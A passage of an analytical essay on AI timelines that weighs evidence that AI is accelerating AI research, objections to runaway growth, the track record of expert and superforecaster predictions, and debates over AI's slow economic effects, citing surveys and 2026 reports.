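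His 98% follows if a larger team speeds up research only by the square root of its size, since a team then has to be 49 times as large to go seven times as fast. OpenAI put nearly this question to its own researchers. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, the answer about headcount implies a speed-up of

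√(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3,

and the answer about compute also gives about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that a speed-up of this size would make overall progress only 10–12% faster, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

The question is a good one because people find it easier to say what they would trade than to guess a multiple. But the question measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful. *My picture of the present in AI*, from spring 2026, estimates that AI was making research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year. Multiplying that by the 1.3 gain over GPT-5.2 gives about 1.8, which is still far from seven. The answers also come from OpenAI, and Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI internally.

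METR has itself warned about self-reports. In a May report on one of its surveys, METR (2026) says that people have trouble answering complicated numerical questions accurately, and in the same month METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for reading too much into a staff survey. Experiments have become difficult too. In February METR (2026) reported that many software developers were refusing to join a trial because it required them to do some work without AI. AI probably helps those developers most, so the trial is likely to understate the speed-up.

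Counts of output are also inconclusive. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. OpenAI told *Fortune* that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). Probably nobody would have bothered with some of that work before agents made it easy.

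### The experiments behind the speed-up

Tadepalli has another explanation for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas on. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) also uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

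L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour and C is compute for experiments. Doubling C above its usual trend makes software progress 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no help from AI at all. Once he allows for such an increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The same formula gives how much faster researchers would have to be, again assuming that software supplies two-thirds of normal progress. The figures would all be higher if they accounted for ideas getting harder to find.

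| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Speed-up of researchers needed if experiment compute is on trend | The same if experiment compute is twice its trend level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 times | 12.4 | 7.1 |

If Anthropic's researchers had twice the usual compute for experiments, the modest speed-up that Tadepalli infers from OpenAI's survey would be enough to explain METR's lower figure for the acceleration, 1.4, but not its main figure, 1.9. So the dispute depends largely on which figure is right and on how many chips the researchers had.

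Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives and has no direct data on them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives the company's total as nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That average growth rate doesn't show whether growth has accelerated recently or how much of the spending went to experiments. METR saw much more of the internal data than Tadepalli did and still arrived at 80%. Its estimate deserves some weight, though METR called the judgment substantially uncertain.

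On Tadepalli's own account, the company buys the extra compute because AI has made researchers more productive. AI is therefore an indirect cause of that part of the speed-up too, which makes it awkward to count the compute as a rival explanation. Separating the two still matters for forecasts, because AI can make researchers faster year after year, while a company can't keep doubling its experiments above trend once it has taken most of the chips available.

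### Google DeepMind's different story

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

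Tadepalli adds that DeepMind has caught up. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people, himself included, had stopped counting it as a leading developer. Its newer models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, do very well on benchmarks. If help from their own AI now determined which companies led, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because its AI was weaker.

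This is good evidence that no company has yet pulled away through self-improvement. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research, since Google could have made up for slower researchers with more chips. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have better models that they haven't released, as Tadepalli acknowledges.

DeepMind's account has since become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Things may have changed within two months, or he may have been using the phrase more loosely than the October report did. The measured trend is better evidence than an executive's remark, but it may now be out of date.

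### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most developed case against the view that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond any human. Thorstad argues that this is an extraordinary claim whose defenders have offered little evidence for it, and gives several reasons to expect that growth in intelligence to slow down instead.

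One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This effect is real, but it doesn't show that r is below 1, because each doubling of research effort can still more than double output. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which is five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Not all of that gain came from research, since chips also needed increasingly expensive factories.

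Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. Progress depends on the slowest essential input, and energy, factories and materials don't improve as fast as software. To compare METR's findings with objections like these, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: how much research labour better AI supplies, how much that labour adds to the total research effort, and how much that effort improves AI.

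Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had expected. On the second, he says the findings count against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third link looks slightly stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but remains uncertain.

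Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear growth in performance, for instance in chess. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds grow exponentially. The benchmark index that METR relied on has a similar weakness, since nobody knows how many of its points separate a good researcher from a superhuman one.

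Most of Thorstad's case therefore still holds, and METR's findings mainly weaken the complaint that there is no evidence on the other side. But he is arguing against a much stronger claim than the one about 2031, which requires an agent that matches top human experts, not one far beyond them. A speed-up that levels off at three times the old pace might be enough to produce such an agent.

### From AI research to every kind of work

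A superhuman AI researcher only has to be superhuman at one job, while TED-AI has to match the top experts at nearly all of them. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project's model treats getting from the first to the second as one more milestone in AI research, but people who expect late dates usually dispute that step. METR's assessment covers research into AI and mostly uses tasks with clear answers, so it gives neither side a reason to change its view.

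AI research is unusually well suited to training agents because the researchers work inside the company, nearly everything they do leaves a digital record, and they can often tell within days whether an experiment worked. An agent learning from its own advice on mergers might have to wait three years to find out whether that advice was good, however many brilliant AI researchers were working on its training. Its developers would also need clients willing to share their records.

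The agent could get around this in several ways. It could study thousands of past mergers, and if it had many clients, it would learn from all of them at once when the results came in. Human advisers don't get quick feedback either, so the agent may not have to meet a very high standard. Most importantly, a superhuman AI researcher could look for a way for AI to learn as much from ten cases as a person does. People can do this, so some method exists. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated research to find it, but Nathan Lambert suspects that faster engineering will mostly produce more of the same kind of model.

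Lifland and colleagues' forecast leaves very little time between superhuman research (SAR) and superhuman work of nearly every kind (TED-AI). Suppose their view amounts to a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2027. A 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the same date then means that TED-AI also arrives by that date in at least half of the cases where SAR does, and perhaps in more than nine out of ten. Nothing in METR's data supports such speed, so one can reject it and still accept everything METR found.

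The claim about 2031 allows several more years. Someone who gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 must give the remaining step less than a one-in-six chance over the following three years to keep the total below one in ten. That is a confident opinion about how quickly AI researchers that don't yet exist would make progress. A sceptic does better to doubt both steps. Neither a 30% chance that SAR arrives early enough to matter nor a 30% chance that TED-AI then follows in time is unreasonable, and together they give a total of 9%.

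While Anthropic's research sped up, agents also improved at work outside AI research, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If those gains came from better general methods, they suggest that progress spreads from one kind of work to another. If they came from paying experts in each field for examples and practice tasks, a superhuman AI researcher would still need people to supply these for every other profession, or a way to do without them. The companies know which explanation is closer to the truth, but they haven't published enough for anyone else to tell.

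## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how they did

Because AI companies publish so little, outsiders have to rely partly on other people's forecasts. Many people reject these forecasts. Some say experts have been predicting human-level AI for seventy years and have always been wrong, while others say the people predicting it now are selling it.

### Always twenty years away

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 if read generously, but only in 2026 if read strictly. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they could do hardly any of it.

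In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts' dates and to those in predictions that had already failed. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient because the date is close enough to be exciting, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives.

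If people say "twenty years" whatever the state of the field, their prediction carries no information and is no reason to raise or lower an estimate. Predictions of a first-time event all fail until it happens, so we would see a long run of failures whether smarter-than-human agents arrive in 2030 or in 2130. The absence of AGI since 1956 is weak evidence about the date, as Davidson's model shows, and the failed predictions add almost nothing to that evidence.

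Experts have disagreed about when human-level AI will arrive, and their forecasts have not always moved later. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 specialists in 1972, their estimates split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a later poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

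That jump may partly reflect a different mix of respondents, since the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. But the survey that produced the 2047 date also gave a 10% chance by 2027, which weakens 2047 as a reason for calm. The typical researcher in 2023 had therefore already accepted something close to the claim about 2031.

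### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022 forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. That year the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%. On three tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, superforecasters had given the scores that models achieved a 7% to 20% chance, and the experts 21% to 44%.

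General caution about technology can't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was about 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 surprised nearly everyone. Todd, who scored several groups of forecasters in October, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but it happened in September 2026. If the chance is the same each year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of it happening by then.

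The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel, LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions every month. LEAP set an easier test, which AI could pass by substantially helping people to solve a Millennium Prize problem. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert still gave this only a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, a panel member who had publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

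He did little better on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 he expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

One widely cited forecasting miss is less striking than it looks because the test had few problems. In a survey that closed in December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the set's 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would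 solve at least five of 15 problems about one time in six.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are a better test because she is a very good forecaster, who came third among 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If the best time horizon is now about a working week, it is at the top of her January range but well short of her March guess, so she may have overcorrected.

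In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts came somewhat closer. He attributes his own misses to two errors. In early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, he assumed it would partly fade. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score of 2% looks hopeless, but if it doubles at regular intervals, it reaches 64% after five doublings. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors and his forecasts had improved. Past underestimates are therefore a poor reason to add a few years of progress to everyone's current forecasts.

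### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 high-profile public predictions, of which five had come due by September. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for being high-profile can't give a reliable success rate. Musk's failure is the most relevant because his milestone was nearly the same as the one in the claim about 2031.

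Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months", which stretches their dates by a factor of up to three. In early 2026, leaders of frontier laboratories were among the forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years. Tripling those times gives three to twelve years, or 2029 to 2038. Todd based his rule on short-range predictions about products, and it may well correct too little for long-range ones.

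The scenario *AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

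Their worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI later abandoned. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Company valuations and the speed-up of AI research also lagged behind the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. Task length increased at 66% of the pace shown on the graph they originally published, but that graph contained an error. Task length increased at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, although they published every prediction and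 result in a spreadsheet.

A sceptic about 2031 gains little from these misses. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 65% of that pace the same events take 51 months, which means mid-2029. For the scenario to end after 2031, the pace would have to average below

33/81 ≈ 41%.

This calculation assumes that the later stages slip no more than the early ones did. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected slower growth in compute and staff. After allowing for that, they put the final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

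Critics often mention that Kokotajlo keeps changing his dates. His median for AGI was around 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared and around 2030 by the end of 2025. In 2026 he moved his dates earlier. The table gives his and Lifland's medians for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
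|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first revision. New data persuaded Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because one model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

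Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and Kokotajlo has moved his both earlier and later, which is less suspicious than always moving in the same direction. But his median shifted by two years within eight months, so planners can't rely on it much. His range is also narrow. In August he gave only a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland, using the same model and data, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

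### From test scores to arrival dates

People who expected rapid progress on benchmarks have been right more often than those who didn't, but there is little evidence that their dates for smarter-than-human AI deserve more trust.

The survey in which Cotra came third shows why. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 participants as mostly junior, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. At the end of 2024, they forecast the scores AI would reach on five tests a year later. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and for open-ended machine learning problems. It was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for computer use and cybersecurity.

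Participants who expected such machines before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate; the later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with how large they thought the long-run risks were.

A forecast of an arrival date combines an estimate of how fast benchmark scores will rise with an estimate of how much high scores matter. Only the first has been tested. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, who for years expected full automation to take decades. Erdil could expect this even if benchmark scores rose quickly, because he thought benchmarks measured less of what matters.

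The 2022 tournament allows a rough calculation of how much the surprises should count. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and subject experts gave 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally would have said 5%. If the four AI results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They weren't independent, because one fact, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, lay behind all of them. Counting them as a single surprise, and using each group's average probability for the four results, gives

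24.6/9.7 ≈ 2.5.

Shifting trust from superforecasters to experts in that ratio raises the estimate from 5% to 6.7%. Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would raise it only to 8.9%, because shifting trust can't push it above the experts' own estimate. Anyone arguing for a higher number has to argue that progress since 2022 should have raised the experts' estimate too.

That argument is good against anyone who predicted a late date because they expected slow progress. A person who thought in 2022 that an olympiad gold medal was decades away, and AGI further still, should now move both dates earlier. Someone who expected the medal and still expects smarter-than-human agents to come late can keep that forecast, but has to name what the tests don't measure.

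Revenue is a partial measure of how useful AI products are. The same 421 people, probably among the most bullish anywhere, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the products more useful than even enthusiasts had expected, though people also pay for tools that help with only part of a job.

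### People with something to sell

AI companies need investors, and investors pay more for a company they think is about to build smarter-than-human agents. This is a reason to distrust what the companies' leaders say, but it doesn't make what they say false.

As with other evidence, the weight of such testimony depends on how much more likely people are to give it when it is true than when it is false. If executives would announce that these agents are near 90% of the time when that is true and 60% of the time when it is false, their announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a probability of 10% to about 14%. If they would announce it equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. A motive to make the claim can therefore make the testimony worthless, but the testimony is evidence against the claim only if people are more likely to make it when it is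 false.

The AI Futures Project gives company researchers' predictions some weight, but not much. It argues that if nobody at the companies believed they could automate coding by 2029, outsiders would take that as a good reason to think it won't happen, so the fact that some do believe it must count at least a little in favour.

Some testimony is also hard to explain as a sales pitch. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People selling a product don't usually ask governments for the ability to hold it back, although a warning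 about dangerous power also advertises that power, and asking for tools to slow down is much easier than slowing down.

Many forecasters have no AI company shares to promote. They include superforecasters, most of the academics who answer surveys, and METR, which took no payment for its work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his equity for refusing. Other cases are mixed. Paul Christiano runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center and used to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, but he recently joined OpenAI's board. Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

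In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport adds a psychological explanation to the financial one for why some people expect superintelligence. He argues that groups of self-described rationalists spent years working out what would happen if a dangerous AI existed. When ChatGPT appeared, they began to assume that one would exist, partly because this made them potential saviours of humanity. He compares them to someone who tells a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone will clone one.

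This may be true of some believers, but it can't explain the researchers who answered the 2023 survey, or Dwarkesh Patel, who spent a year and a half stressing what models couldn't learn before he came to expect superintelligence by 2030. In a reply under the essay, an AI safety researcher agreed with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it won't arrive within five years. But he thought it would be far too confident to be 95% sure that it is more than 20 years away. He added that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people should certainly be giving talks about how to contain it.

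Newport reasonably asks for a mechanism, and evidence about what AI contributes to AI research is a better answer than anyone's biography. Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun's company needs investors who believe that language models won't lead to smarter-than-human AI, and a well-known critic of AI would lose some standing if such AI arrived.

### Where informed people stand now

| Forecaster | Forecast | Year made |
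|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 1% for AGI by 2030 | 2022 |
| Subject experts in the same tournament | 9% for AGI by 2030 | 2022 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task | 2023 |
| LEAP's experts | 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 | 2025 |
| Ege Erdil | About 20% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | 2026 |
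| Paul Christiano | One in three for superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Above 50% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | 2026 |

LEAP's "rapid" scenario includes AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The 23% comes from *Introducing LEAP*, where a commenter argues that the organisers misreported the answers to this question, so it is rough at best. Christiano gave his estimate to Patel in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), and he meant a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

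The lowest figures are the oldest and predate almost everything AI achieved in 2025 and 2026. The highest come from podcast guests invited to talk about superintelligence, who are not a random sample of informed people.

Erdil and Kokotajlo have discussed their disagreement directly. Erdil, who expects slower progress, works at Google DeepMind, while Kokotajlo works for a non-profit, which is the reverse of what you would expect if the hype argument were right. They differ mainly over whether better AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and data long enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably happen, and that weaknesses such as learning slowly from data will then disappear.

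Both men agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and another year of measurements like METR's could provide evidence that strong in either direction.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Suppose, as a simplification, that this date and his 20% describe the same event and that the remaining chance is spread evenly over the years from 2029 to 2040. His probability by the end of 2031 is then

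1 − 0.8 × (0.5/0.8)^(3/12) ≈ 29%.

Starting from 10% instead of 20% gives about 22%. Full automation would include physical work, so it is probably harder to achieve than smarter-than-human agents, and these figures may be too low for those agents.

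## Whether slow effects on the economy count against early arrival

Agents that match top experts could exist in 2030 and still take decades to change how most people work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting such a delay. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy gradually. Other people go further and treat the lack of economic change as evidence that smarter-than-human agents are far off, but that claim needs a separate argument.

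### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods, such as language models, from building useful applications and from people adopting those applications. Each of the three has its own speed limits.

Researchers slow progress in methods by concentrating on popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the other two stages would still take time.

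Applications develop slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. In offices, much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the cycle in each industry or even each company.

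Adoption depends on habits, rules and how firms organise work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. Even if AI had done all that work instantly, productivity would have risen by less than 4%, so a small total effect can result from light use as easily as from weak tools.

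### The dispute over hospital tools

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold the tool after it had done well in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They conclude that safety concerns make adoption very slow in high-stakes work.

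The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that *AI as Normal Technology* looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted the sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a lot of money and train its staff, but a doctor could start using ChatGPT just by opening it. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they had used it for clinical decisions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the reply, says that he and many of his colleagues regularly ask a language model to look for problems in a treatment plan.

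Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, citing an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors in the survey used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is sensible for doctors to ask AI for a second opinion, because even unreliable AI can catch errors. They consider this very different from letting AI make the decision.

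The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys that asked different questions, and both are too old to show what doctors do now. The sepsis tool is also an awkward example of caution. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017, and that it didn't need approval from the US drug regulator. Hospitals did use it, but it brought little benefit because it was bad at finding sepsis. ChatGPT, by contrast, spread through the profession quickly without replacing doctors.

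The AI Futures Project's other reply, which matters more for the claim about 2031, is that AI could speed up its own development even if hospitals ignored it completely. Only AI companies would have to adopt it, and they are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and eager to use it.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that raising intelligence beyond the human level would bring a matching increase in power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains. They see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI. In chess the person adds almost nothing, because the machine's speed decides the game, but they think few real tasks are like that.

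Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It notes that in 1980 someone might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but superforecasters later did better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought the limit was fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, will improve human forecasters too.

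The prediction about persuasion now looks weaker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test, so the donation result doesn't show that AI is better than humans at persuading people to harm themselves.

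The claim about 2031 could be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about power, because an agent could be as good as the best tax lawyer while a tax lawyer using the same agent was better.

### What the 2026 figures show

AI has had modest economic effects so far. *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

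In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. This small gain comes from spending on AI and rising share prices, not from work that AI does. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to 47%, which is still extremely fast for a company of that size.

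The two sets of figures are compatible. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of US output, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained twice what they paid, the effect would be hard to find in national statistics. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for two more years, it would reach about $1.5 trillion a year, and benefits on that scale should be easy to see in those statistics.

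These figures are strong evidence that AI has not yet suddenly transformed the economy. They also count against expecting it to do so next year, because most firms have barely begun to reorganise their work. They are much weaker evidence about what the best agents can do now, and weaker still about what agents will be able to do in 2031.

### If agents were that good

Many sceptics think the lack of economic value shows that agents lack ability. They argue that if agents could do expert work cheaply, firms would already have replaced their staff. This is largely right about today's agents, but the claim about 2031 doesn't require today's agents to match top experts. To count against that claim, the argument has to show that the remaining gap between agents and top experts is wide.

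Software is a good place to test how quickly AI affects the economy, because agents are especially capable there, companies have adopted them quickly and few regulations limit their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined layoffs blamed on AI and found other explanations every time. The payments company Block, for example, cut 4,000 jobs after more than tripling its staff during the pandemic. New York asks companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the reports.

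But Narayanan and Kapoor add that layoffs are the wrong measure, because companies that benefit from AI tend to hire fewer people rather than fire employees who know how to use it. The evidence on hiring is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

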